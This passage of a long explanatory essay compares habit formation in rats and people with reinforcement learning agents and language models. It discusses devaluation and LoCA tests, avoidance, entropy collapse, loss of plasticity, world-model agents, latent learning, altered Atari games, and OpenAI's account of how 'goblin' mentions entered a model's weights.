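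Researchers also need to check what people know about the outcome. Someone who has forgotten what an action leads to cannot adjust when that outcome loses its value, even with unlimited time. In Rafei and colleagues' experiment, people correctly identified which organisation led to which outcome 93 per cent of the time at the start, but only 79 per cent after six days. Those who knew less tended to adjust less, even though the researchers had corrected everyone's mistakes before the test. People may have concentrated on which response earned points and paid little attention to the pictures of faces and landscapes that the researchers treated as goals.

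Poor knowledge of outcomes can also contribute to habit formation, because as an action becomes routine, people have less reason to remember its particular outcome. But forgetting cannot explain why rats became sensitive to the outcome's value again when Coutureau and Killcross inactivated their infralimbic cortex. Those rats had kept the knowledge but were not using it. People who know which outcome an action produces may also still want that outcome, as some did in the snack experiments.

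The dispute affects how psychologists understand obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which people feel driven to repeat actions such as washing or checking. De Wit and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which patients and healthy volunteers learned to avoid shocks. After three trials per signal, both groups were about equally good at not responding to a signal when its shock was no longer possible. After another 30 trials per signal, the patients responded to the harmless signal more than the volunteers did. This looks like faster habit formation in the patients, since the difference appeared only with practice.

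But both groups may have formed equally strong habits, with only the healthy volunteers able to override them. Two other findings support this interpretation. In a similar task, patients' failures to adjust were associated with unusual activity in the caudate, which helps support goal-directed control, while the researchers found no difference in the putamen. In another task, patients who made more errors knew less about which outcome each response produced, but their errors were unrelated to how well they knew which response went with each picture.

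Brain imaging of healthy people suggests that both goal-directed and habitual control contribute to mistakes. Watson, van Wingen and de Wit (2018), in *Conflicted between Goal-Directed and Habitual Control, an fMRI Investigation*, scanned 23 people who had to respond quickly to pictures of fruit while ignoring those that led to devalued outcomes. Mistaken responses were associated with greater activity in the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements. People with more activity in the caudate and part of the prefrontal cortex during training made better choices later. However, the median number of mistakes was only five in 72 opportunities.

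Weak goal-directed control better explains most failures in untimed devaluation tests, particularly when people do not know what the outcome is or are worse at planning in general. It cannot explain the effect of practice in Hardwick's experiment, where people knew the new rule and could follow it when they had time. There, 4,000 trials of practice produced a response that people could override only if they had about 600 milliseconds.

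## Why further experience may not correct an outdated habit

An animal that fails a devaluation test may still learn once its action has new consequences, as Adams's heavily trained rats did when pressing produced pellets again. Slow relearning is a different problem from failing the test, and more experience should solve it. But a habit can keep an agent away from the experience it needs, and long training can leave the agent exploring too little, or learning too poorly, to benefit from new results. An action may also return after it has stopped.

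### Avoidance that protects itself

An agent that keeps taking an action will find out if the results get worse, but once it stops, it will not find out if they improve.

Suppose a robot can reach its charging station by a short path or a long one. The long path is worth 0.5. The short path used to cross a hazard, so its cached value is −1. Somebody then removes the hazard, which makes the short path worth 1. The robot still takes the long path, because it has the higher cached value, and earns the 0.5 it predicted. Its prediction error is zero, and the short path's cached value stays at −1 no matter how many trips the robot makes. If repetition also builds habits, each trip strengthens the tendency to take the long path.

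An agent that learns a model can have the same problem if it perceives no sign of the change. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, describes mazes in which stepping on lava initially gave a reward of −1 and ended the episode. Balloch then made the lava safe, which opened a shortcut. Agents using some exploration methods found the shortcut, but agents using other methods never did. Dreamer, an algorithm that trains its policy on the predictions of a learned model, also never found it. When Balloch instead made safe lava harmful, Dreamer adapted fully, presumably because its old route crossed the lava.

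The people in de Wit and colleagues' shock experiment were in an easier position, because they could tell from the disconnected electrodes that the danger had gone, without having to risk a shock.

*A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Prasad, 2027), which appeared in July 2026, compared avoidance with other behaviours that distorted rewards can produce. Prasad trained agents in small grid worlds with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. Each agent's training included one of seven changes, and Prasad named the resulting behaviours after psychiatric disorders, as analogies. Six changes altered the reward, and the seventh lowered the discount factor, which gave later rewards less weight.

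To produce "anxiety", for example, Prasad penalised agents whenever a threat was in view. The agents could go to a valuable goal through a corridor lined with lava, or to an equally distant goal in the open that was worth 15 per cent as much. Agents without the penalty chose the valuable goal 73 per cent of the time, and those with the largest penalty never chose it.

Prasad then trained the most severely affected agents further, either with the change still in place or with normal training restored. Each condition had five agents per behaviour. Recovery means a lower number for the first three behaviours in the table and a higher number for the rest.

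| Behaviour | Measure | Change kept | Change removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching lava | Death rate | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Returning to a checkpoint | Checking rate | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Staying on a "drug" tile | Share of time there | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Hardly moving | Share of actions that were forward moves | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Avoiding the goal near lava | Choice of that goal | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Avoiding a tile that gave shocks | Use of the short route past it | 0.00 | 0.20 |
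| Taking a smaller reward sooner | Choice of the larger, later reward | 0.11 | 0.00 |

Agents that went to the lava, the checkpoint or the drug tile could learn on their next visit that going there no longer brought a reward. The avoidant agents kept to a safe option that still gave them some reward, so they rarely saw evidence that the danger had gone. Prasad gives the same explanation for the agents that kept taking the smaller reward.

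With only five agents, the average of 0.20 for each kind of avoidance had a 95 per cent margin of 0.39 on either side. The margin would be the same if one agent had recovered completely and the other four not at all, so recovery may have depended on whether an agent happened to try the avoided route.

A further experiment supports this. Prasad penalised the safe option and gradually reduced the penalty to zero, much as a therapist might stop a patient from avoiding something they fear. In later tests without the penalty, 15 agents chose the goal near lava 93 per cent of the time, and 10 agents chose the route past the shock tile 90 per cent of the time. Offering a reward for reaching the avoided place had not worked, because the agents never went there to collect it. The avoidant agents could evidently still learn, but they had lacked the necessary experience.

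### Fewer alternatives and smaller updates

Occasional random choices would let the robot discover that the short path is safe, but slowly. At a learning rate of 0.1, it has to take the short path 14 times before the cached value rises from −1 to above 0.5. If it tries the short path on 5 per cent of trips, this takes about 280 trips.

Designers often reduce both exploration and the learning rate as training goes on, because random actions lose reward and large updates let chance events change the estimates too much. If the robot tried the short path on only 1 per cent of trips and had a learning rate of 0.01, it would need about 13,800 trips to take that path the necessary 138 times.

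Exploration can also decline without anyone planning it. Policy-gradient training makes rewarded actions more likely, so the agent samples the alternatives less often and has fewer chances to strengthen them. Researchers track this decline by measuring entropy, which is high when a policy spreads probability evenly over many actions and zero when it always takes the same one. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring.

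Low entropy is a particular problem for methods such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which developers use to train language models. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average and weakens those that score below it. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) points out that this comparison provides less information as the answers become more alike.

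Suppose a model gives the same answer 99 per cent of the time and writes eight answers per question. In about 92 per cent of groups, all eight answers are the same. They all get the same reward, so none is above or below the group's average and the weights do not change. This is true whether the shared reward is 1, 0 or −1. If the answer has become wrong, these groups do not correct it, even though all eight answers in each group are wrong.

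The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes models becoming resistant to updates after their policies settle too early on one solution. A common remedy is to make the model sample more randomly during training, but *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that this only delayed the decline in entropy. When entropy keeps falling and reward has stopped improving, the training method in *Long-MDR* (2026) returns the model to a checkpoint from before the collapse, then continues with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. Falling entropy alone does not trigger this, since a policy should become more certain as it finds actions that work.

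If a designer fixes the weights after training, experience cannot correct the policy. Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, note that this is the usual practice with learned robot controllers. Their own system restarts learning when its predictions become unusually inaccurate. When they weakened a joint of a simulated walking figure, it recovered most of its performance within 10,000 steps, or about two minutes of simulated time. But a robot that always took the long path would encounter no surprises, so the system would not restart learning.

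### Networks that become worse at learning

Sometimes an agent has the right experience and keeps updating its weights, but still does not improve. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) reports that neural networks can have a primacy bias, fitting their earliest experiences so closely that they learn poorly from later ones. In an extreme demonstration, the researchers let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points and updated its networks 100,000 times on those alone. They then trained it normally, but it had not recovered after almost a million more steps.

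In another experiment, an agent performed badly because it made nine updates after every step. Nikishin and colleagues gave its stored experience to an agent with fresh networks, which quickly learned to perform well. The failing agent had therefore collected good enough data but could not learn from it.

One remedy is to periodically reset some or all of an agent's network weights to random values while keeping its stored experience. On a set of simulated control tasks, this raised the average score from 501 to 656 for one algorithm and from 569 to 762 for another, leaving out the best and worst quarters of the results. These tasks did not change during training. If the reward had changed, some of the stored experience would have been out of date, and a reset agent could have relearned the old habit from it.

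A network can also become worse at learning new tasks in general, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This differs from forgetting, which affects tasks the network has already learned. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained networks to distinguish one pair of image categories after another, such as cats and houses, then stop signs and school buses. The networks reached up to 88 per cent accuracy on early pairs. By the 2,000th pair, they did little better than a simple linear model, and sometimes worse.

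Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant to walk, changing the friction of the floor every two million steps. An agent using standard PPO did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. Even with constant friction, its performance collapsed after about three million steps. Two remedies largely preserved its ability to adapt: L2 regularisation, which keeps the network's weights small, and continual backpropagation, which also resets a few little-used units at a time.

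Researchers still find loss of plasticity in newer experiments but disagree about its causes. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they have moved from explanations based on early overfitting towards measurable changes, such as inactive units and growing weights. *AltNet* (2025) describes the precise cause as unknown.

Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on three simulated movement tasks with noisy observations or actions. They measured plasticity by how well a network could learn random changes to its own outputs. On the two harder tasks, agents lost the most plasticity early in training. Periodic resets helped most as the observations became noisier. In one of these tasks, however, agents without resets failed mainly because their value estimates grew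 uncontrollably. Some apparent primacy bias may therefore come from unstable values rather than overfitting to early data.

*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the problem in PPO to declining exploration. An agent that controls a robot's joints typically draws its movements from a normal distribution, whose standard deviation, σ, often shrinks during training, making the movements less varied. Grieco and colleagues show that the gradients grow roughly in proportion to 1/σ, and the curvature of the training objective in proportion to 1/σ². If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, the gradients become about ten times as large and the curvature about a hundred times as large, so updates that used to be safe can damage the policy.

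The researchers repeated the experiment with the ant. When they made standard PPO follow the values of σ from a run with L2 regularisation, it performed about as well as the regularised agent. Lowering the learning rate as σ shrank prevented a collapse, but the agent earned only slightly more than 2,000 per episode, compared with about 4,000 for agents that could still adapt. Continual backpropagation had done best in Dohare and colleagues' comparison, but it earned 20 per cent less than L2 regularisation when Grieco and colleagues removed the random variation from the final policies.

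The researchers also trained a robot arm to reach targets and then locked one of its joints. Resetting σ to its original value let the arm learn the altered task within 100 rounds of further training, while arms that kept a small σ did much worse. The researchers left the other weights unchanged, so the network could still learn once the arm tried more varied movements. This evidence applies to PPO with normally distributed actions. Other methods may lose plasticity for other reasons, and *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) attributes the loss to gradients that become too small, not too large.

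Language models can lose plasticity too. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation. They regularly trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese to see how efficiently it learned. Every model eventually became less efficient at learning Vietnamese, although the effect was small and appeared later in larger models. The three smallest models also got worse when trained on a constant mixture of the eight languages.

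The researchers estimate that the amount of training before the decline begins grows with the number of parameters to the power of 0.83. By this estimate, the decline would begin after about 1.8 trillion words and word fragments for a model with a billion parameters, and after about 9 trillion for one with seven billion. These models learned to predict text and did not have to give up a rewarded action, so the results do not show how long an outdated habit would last.

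Earlier training can also make later learning faster. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) trained pairs of identical small language models on a game in which they chose A or B twice. One model in each pair usually earned a reward for choosing B and then A. The other received the same rewards whatever it chose. Both then trained on a new task, and the model whose rewards had depended on its choices improved more in all eight pairs. Models that had received no rewards did about as well as those whose rewards had ignored their choices, so most of the difference came from the benefit of having control rather than harm from lacking it. The first stage lasted only 64 updates, so these results are compatible with a loss of plasticity after much longer training.

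### Extinguished actions that return

Extinction is the decline of an action after it stops earning a reward. A simple cached-value learner extinguishes a habit by unlearning it. If the value of pressing a lever falls from 1 to 0 and rewards then return, the learner has to build that value up again. At a learning rate of 0.1, it needs seven rewarded presses to get back above 0.5. Animals can start responding again much faster than this.

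Pauli and colleagues describe models that explain the difference. In these models, when the rewards stop, an agent can infer that it is in a different context. It stops pressing there but keeps the old link between the lever and the press. When a pellet arrives, the agent infers that the old context has returned and can use the link immediately.

The same explanation predicts that an action could return without any reward. If a rat learned to press in one chamber and stopped pressing in another, it might start again when returned to the first. Psychologists call this renewal. An artificial agent could do the same if it could tell retraining from ordinary use based on its observations. Its designer would see the action disappear during retraining and might wrongly conclude that the agent had unlearned it. Prasad tested recovered agents in the environment where they had learned to avoid the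 danger, which is a good place to look for renewal. Prasad did not test whether a single new shock would bring the avoidance back.

A rat that wants pellets has a good reason to press again when they reappear, so a quick return to pressing is not enough to show that a habit has survived. A stricter test would combine renewal with devaluation. After the rat stopped pressing in the second chamber, the experimenter would make it averse to the pellets and return it to the first chamber without delivering any. If it then pressed as much as a rat that still liked pellets, the habit would have survived extinction.

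## Tests of reinforcement learning agents after the reward changes

Researchers can test artificial agents with a version of outcome devaluation. They train an agent to reach a reward, let it discover that the reward has shrunk, and then check whether it still heads for that reward from places it has not visited since the change. An agent that has learned a model of its world should be able to work out whether the reward is still worth pursuing from those places, but several well-known model-based agents have failed this test.

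### The Local Change Adaptation test

The test is called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues introduced it in *The LoCA Regret* (2020), taking the idea from experiments on animals and people. The agent's world has two places that end an episode, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. Reaching T1 pays 4, reaching T2 pays 2 and nothing else pays. Around T1 is a zone that the agent can enter but not leave. The simplest form of the test has three stages:

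1. The agent trains from starting points all over the world, until it has learned to head for T1 from almost anywhere.
2. The reward at T1 drops to 1. The agent now starts every episode inside the zone, so it experiences the new reward but sees nothing of the world outside. It gets no signal that anything has changed.
3. The researchers switch off learning and start the agent from points all over the world again. From most of them, it should now go to T2.

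The second stage corresponds to feeding a rat the devalued pellets with no lever in the chamber. In the third stage, switching off the agent's learning serves the same purpose as withholding the food from the rat.

In one of van Seijen and colleagues' tasks, a small change to the reward in one place reverses the best direction almost everywhere. The discount factor is 0.97, so a reward loses half its value over about 23 steps. Before the change, T1 is the better choice unless T2 is at least 23 steps nearer, and afterwards T2 is better unless T1 is nearer by at least that much.

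In the original version, the agent then trained everywhere again, and the researchers measured how much training it lost before it reliably reached T2. An agent that went to T2 straight away scored zero. They compared several methods on a grid of 100 locations, and also measured how long each took to learn the final task from scratch:

| Method | Steps lost, learning from scratch | Steps lost after the change |
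|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (cached values) | 68,250 | 39,520 |
| Sarsa(λ), a faster model-free method | 30,090 | 14,920 |
| Learned model with full planning | 7,290 | 0 |
| The same, with irrelevant information making the world five times larger | 32,980 | 0 |
| Learned model, updating only the value of the current location | 10,250 | 1,720 |

Sarsa(λ) and the planner in the larger world took about equally long to learn from scratch, but only the planner adapted at once when the reward changed. How fast an agent learns one task is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond to such a change.

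The researchers then tested MuZero, an agent that plans with a learned model and had achieved some of the best results on Atari video games. They used a task in which a car with a weak engine can either climb a hill (T1) or nearly stop at the bottom (T2). With its best settings, MuZero lost 2,240 steps after the change, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ). MuZero had been slightly slower than Sarsa(λ) when learning from scratch, so it must have reused something it had learned. But an ideal planner would have lost no steps, and with other settings MuZero lost up to 6,120.

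In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022), Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues pointed out that good exploration could improve an agent's score on this measure as much as good planning, because an agent that can train everywhere again may recover through ordinary experience. They therefore dropped the extra training and tested only whether an agent could reach nearly the best possible return while its training was confined to the zone.

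### Why only one of three planners adapted

Wan and colleagues first tried three simple methods on a grid where a quarter of all moves went in a random direction. Each method learned a model of the grid and used it to update one stored value per step. They differed in which value they updated and how far ahead the model predicted:

| Model predicts | Value updated at each step | Learned the first task? | Switched to T2? |
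|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | A location chosen at random | Yes | Yes |
| One step ahead | The agent's current location | Yes | No |
| Two steps ahead | A location chosen at random | Yes | No |

All three learned the first task about equally fast, so nothing in their early performance distinguished the one that would adapt.

A corridor example shows what goes wrong when an agent updates only its current location. Four locations, A, B, C and D, lie in a row from left to right, with T2 to the left of A and T1 to the right of D. D is the only location in the zone, and the discount factor is 0.9.

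| Location | Value before the change | Stored value after visits to D only | Correct new value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.92 | 2.92 | 2.00 |
| B | 3.24 | 3.24 | 1.80 |
| C | 3.60 | 3.60 | 1.62 |
| D | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The agent chooses each move by looking one step ahead and comparing stored values. At C, the stored value is 1.00 for D and 3.24 for B, so the agent goes back to B. At B, the stored value for C is still 3.60, so the agent returns to C. It keeps moving between B and C until the episode ends, earning no reward.

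Wan and colleagues saw the same thing on their grid. The two model-based methods that failed to adapt mostly moved back and forth, and earned less than Sarsa(λ), which kept going to T1 and collecting the reward of 1 there. So an agent with a model can respond to a change and still earn less than one that keeps its old behavior.

The model used by the agent in the corridor contains the new reward at T1, the old reward at T2 and every move between them, which is all the information the agent needs. But the stored values outside D do not yet reflect the change. If learning were switched back on, each visit to B or C would lower the value there, and the agent would reach T2 within ten moves. Wan and colleagues think outdated values partly explain MuZero's results, because MuZero also updates values only for situations it has visited.

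The two-step model fails for another reason. Given a location and a first action, it predicts where the agent will be after two steps. It isn't given the second action, so its predictions reflect whatever the agent usually did next. In the corridor, the trained agent always turned right at A, so the model predicts that a step left from B leads back to B, even though a second step left would lead to T2. The agent can't correct the model while confined to the zone, because it gets no new experience of A or B. The successor representation has the same weakness, since its predictions also assume the old policy.

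Van Seijen and colleagues had found that this problem gets worse as the model looks further ahead. Agents with a model that predicted one step ahead lost 42,980 steps when learning from scratch but 1,680 after the change. The losses were 40,250 and 24,870 with two-step predictions, and 34,510 and 34,770 with five-step predictions. Longer predictions helped agents learn a single task but removed most of the advantage of having a model when the task changed.

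### When the model is out of date

Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that use neural networks to learn models from images. PlaNet uses its model to search for a good sequence of actions each time it acts. DreamerV2, a version of Dreamer, trains a policy on experience generated by its model. Each agent had to move the tip of a simulated two-joint arm to one of two targets. Both learned the first task, but neither adapted when the reward at T1 fell.

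Both agents train their models on a large store of past experience, most of which is out of date just after a change. Suppose the store contains N old visits to T1, each with a reward of 4, and n new visits with a reward of 1. A model trained equally on all of them will predict roughly the average:

(4N + n)/(N + n)

This falls below 2, the reward at T2, only when n is more than 2N, which means the agent must visit T1 more than twice as many times after the change as it did before. In the experiment, DreamerV2 still overestimated the reward at T1 after the researchers let it train everywhere again.

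Emptying the store when the reward changed let DreamerV2 learn the correct reward at T1, but its predictions for the rest of the world became completely wrong because it had no experience from there left to train on. Neural networks often lose old knowledge when they train only on new data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. An agent with a large store learns the new reward too slowly, while one with a small store forgets the alternatives. A simpler planner whose model did not use a neural network avoided both problems and adapted well.

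PlaNet heads for T1 because its model still predicts a high reward there, much like a rat that has not yet tasted the devalued food. In a devaluation test, this failure would look like a habit, but it has a different cause.

Later work supports the view that these agents fail to adapt because of how they maintain their models. In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023), Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues got PlaNet and DreamerV2 to adapt by deleting only the old experiences that resembled new ones. In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup got them to adapt faster by using separate reward models for different parts of the world. The unmodified agents failed again in their experiments. The results were similar when the rewards were noisy and the zone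 around T1 became slippery.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues describe LoCA as an analytical tool, not a benchmark of general ability. It tests whether an agent can apply new information to places it has not recently visited. The researchers put the agent right next to the change, so LoCA does not test exploration. An agent could pass and still fail to discover that a path it always avoids has become safe.

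### World-model agents since DreamerV2

The results for MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2 date from 2020 to 2022. Researchers studying DreamerV3, which followed in 2023, have mostly changed how the environment works and kept the reward the same.

Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, trained DreamerV3 to make a simulated figure walk, then doubled gravity or halved the strength of its motors. An agent that continued training with its old experience did not recover, while one that discarded most of that experience did. Over the 90,000 frames after gravity doubled, the first agent's average return was 260 and the second's was 414. When gravity rose by half, the agent that kept its old experience recovered to a return of about 900, while the one that discarded most of it reached about 716. Old data therefore remains a problem for DreamerV3 after a severe change but can help after a mild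 one. Yang ran each comparison three times, always starting from the same trained agent.

Other researchers have deliberately kept the reward fixed. Domberg and Schildbach, whose robots adapt to changes such as a weakened joint, leave changes in the reward function to future work. The system in *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) freezes DreamerV3's reward predictor and updates only its predictions of movement. This lets a damaged robot adapt without receiving any reward, but it would also keep the robot pursuing the old reward if its operators wanted something else.

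An accurate model may not be enough either, because Dreamer acts through a trained policy. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained DreamerV3 on four small grid tasks in sequence and kept all of its experience. After the last task, its average score on the second had fallen to between 0.25 and 0.51 in three runs, below the pass mark of 0.6. Its model could still distinguish success from failure on the second task as well as it could when the agent first learned that task.

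Nijjer then froze the model and tried to restore the skill using only imagined experience. Dreamer's usual reinforcement learning method failed in all three runs, but training the policy to imitate the best quarter of its imagined attempts worked in all three. The model therefore contained enough information for the task, but the usual training had not turned it into behaviour. The study shows only that a policy can fail to use information in its model. It does not demonstrate habit, because the agent lost an old skill rather than keeping an old action. The study was small, and Nijjer does not claim that the result holds for larger agents or more complex environments.

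Balloch explains that Dreamer could in principle do better because its policy trains entirely on imagined experience. It could learn a new behaviour without acting in the world, provided that its reward model is reasonably accurate and its experience covers enough of the world. But as an agent improves, it spends most of its time on the best route it has found, and its model can end up accurate only along that route. When the goal changes, the agent needs information about the routes it stopped taking.

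None of these experiments lowers the value of a familiar outcome and then tests DreamerV3 elsewhere, so they don't establish whether it would pass the LoCA test. Together with the earlier results, they show that a world model does not guarantee goal-directed behaviour. The model may contain an outdated reward or assume an outdated policy. Even if the model is correct, the agent may act on stored values or a policy that have not been updated to match. An agent can also learn about its world without a separate model. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) reports that a model-free agent's value estimates had come to reflect facts about its game, such as the limit on the available reward.

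### Goals an agent has only passed

In the LoCA test, the best new destination is one that already gave a reward. An agent may also need to pursue something that has never rewarded it. Rats can do this. In experiments that Hugh Blodgett began in 1929 and Tolman later developed, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but went straight to them when later put back hungry or thirsty. Psychologists call this latent learning.

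In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) built a version of the experiment for artificial agents. Each maze was a grid of rooms containing 20 objects, and the agent could see only a five-by-five patch around itself. A cue indicated which object to find. In each maze, five of the objects were never used as goals during training, though the agent passed them many times. These five were different in each maze, so the agent could learn from other mazes what the cue for each object meant.

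The researchers trained some agents by reinforcement learning on 3,072 mazes and others to imitate the best routes through 100 smaller ones. They tested whether the agents could reach familiar goals from new starting points, and whether they could reach the five objects that had never been goals. Both kinds of agent did much worse with these objects, and probably reached some of them by wandering around. The reinforcement learning agents had also been trained to reconstruct what they saw, so they had not simply learned to ignore everything except the goal.

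Lampinen and colleagues found a clearer example in a task with codes. They trained a neural network on thousands of codebooks, each matching 40 symbols with their encoded forms. For some codebooks, the network saw the full codebook but never practised encoding certain symbols. It could recite the codebook from memory, and it could encode those symbols correctly when the codebook was in its input, but it almost never encoded them correctly without it.

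The researchers then placed records of relevant past episodes in the agent's context for it to consult while acting. On the codes, this almost eliminated the gap. In the mazes, agents of both kinds became significantly better at reaching unused objects, but were still much worse at this than at reaching familiar goals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that working out a long route from old episodes is harder than looking up a single fact.

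The researchers also selected episodes they knew were relevant, and for the imitation agents they chose ones that had started at or near the agent's current location. In ordinary use, an agent would have to find such episodes itself. The reinforcement learning agents also had to learn how to use the records. Training episodes with several goals in the same maze helped, because the agents could practice using what they had just seen. Agents trained on one goal per episode, or on only 100 mazes, still failed with the records available.

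*Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) reports that language models can show latent learning, improving through unrewarded exploration alone. This need not contradict Lampinen and colleagues' findings, because a model can get better at a task in general without being able to retrieve a particular fact that it did not need before.

An agent that can't find an unused object may not know the way, in which case habit is not the cause of its failure. Similarly, some people failed devaluation tests because they had forgotten what their actions led to. But the practical result is much the same as with a habit, because the agent can't reach a new goal that it had every opportunity to learn about.

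### Agents that fail at easier games

Researchers can also change a task without changing its goal. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) altered Atari games by changing values in the console's memory during play. In Pong, for example, the computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can tell where the ball is by watching its opponent. In the altered version, the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball, which should make no difference to a player watching the ball.

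Delfosse and colleagues tested agents trained with PPO, the policy-gradient method in Prasad's avoidance experiments. They also trained new agents on the altered games, and had at least three people play each game. The table gives some of the average scores:

| Game and change | Agent, original game | Same agent, altered game | Agent trained on altered game | People, original game | People, altered game |
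|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stops after returning the ball | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway: all cars move at the same speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Freeway: all cars are the same colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Boxing: one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
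| Kangaroo: no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

In the first five rows, agents trained on the altered game did well, so the game was still playable and the original agents' training must have been the problem. In Kangaroo, even agents trained on the altered game scored nothing. The player has to climb to a baby kangaroo and can earn points on the way by punching monkeys. Removing the monkeys made the game easier, and people climbed safely to the top, but the agents never found the reward there. Their failure is therefore one of exploration and provides little evidence about whether old behaviour persists.

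A larger study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025), compared several kinds of agent with about 130 people on 15 games, using one altered version of each. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the altered version for 15 minutes each. People did better on the altered version of 13 games, slightly worse on one and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man.

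The agents' scores fell on most of the games. Even the most robust of the standard agents, which used the same learning algorithm as Lampinen and colleagues' maze agents, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games. Changes of colour hardly affected agents that received a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels, but most of these agents still did badly when the gameplay changed.

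People had already played for about half an hour when they reached the altered version, and they could keep learning as they played it, while the agents' weights were fixed. This gave people an advantage, and some of their improvement may be due to practice. But practice can't explain why the agents got so much worse at games that had become easier.

These results show that the agents had learned responses to details of the training games, such as the position of the opponent's paddle. They do not show that the agents were insensitive to an outcome's value, because in most of the altered games the same achievements still earned points. An agent may do badly only because it no longer recognises the situation. The LoCA test changes the reward but keeps everything the agent sees the same.

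HackAtari can also change what earns points, but Delfosse and colleagues used this to train agents on new objectives, not to test agents that had already learned the old ones. The result of such a test would be easy to predict for the agents in these comparisons, because agents with fixed weights do not respond to a new reward. It would be more informative to test an agent that plans with a learned model of reward, but Blüml and colleagues did not include one.

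## Habits and changed instructions in language models

A game-playing agent with fixed weights cannot respond to a new reward, but people can give a language model a new goal through a written instruction. The model's weights usually stay fixed during use. The instruction goes into its context, along with the rest of the conversation and a record of its actions so far. If the model keeps acting as before despite a new instruction, the cause could be in its weights or its context.

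Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, test whether a tendency came from the context or is stored in the weights by starting a new conversation with nothing carried over. Only a tendency stored in the weights remains. Researchers also have to leave out any summaries or memory files that the system saved from earlier conversations, because these are part of the context. A user can correct behaviour that came from the context by clearing it, but changing the weights usually takes more training.

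### How goblins got into the weights

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a verbal habit that a reward produced by accident. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175 per cent more often and "gremlin" 52 per cent more often. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI noticed that many of the mentions were in responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful and enthusiastic. This personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as in its other responses.

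The instruction explained only part of this. OpenAI took outputs from reinforcement learning and compared those with the creature words to those without them on the same tasks. The reward for sounding nerdy favoured the outputs with creatures in 76.2 per cent of the datasets checked. The developers had wanted to reward a playful style, and outputs in that style happened to mention goblins.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the instruction as with it. OpenAI also used some of its models' outputs for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. Many of the examples for GPT-5.5 contained goblins and gremlins, so a new model could learn to use the words without any further reward.

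OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures fell in GPT-5.4. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to discourage such mentions. It also published a command that removes the instruction for users who like goblins, which would be pointless unless the tendency were still in the weights.

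The goblins kept appearing after the setting in which they were rewarded was gone, but the case only loosely resembles that of the rat that keeps pressing a lever. The rat keeps an action it learned earlier, whereas GPT-5.5 was a new model that learned the words during its own training, and nobody devalued an outcome. The case does show that a reward limited to one situation can change behaviour in others, and that removing the reward does not undo what has already been learned from it.

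### Instructions that go against training

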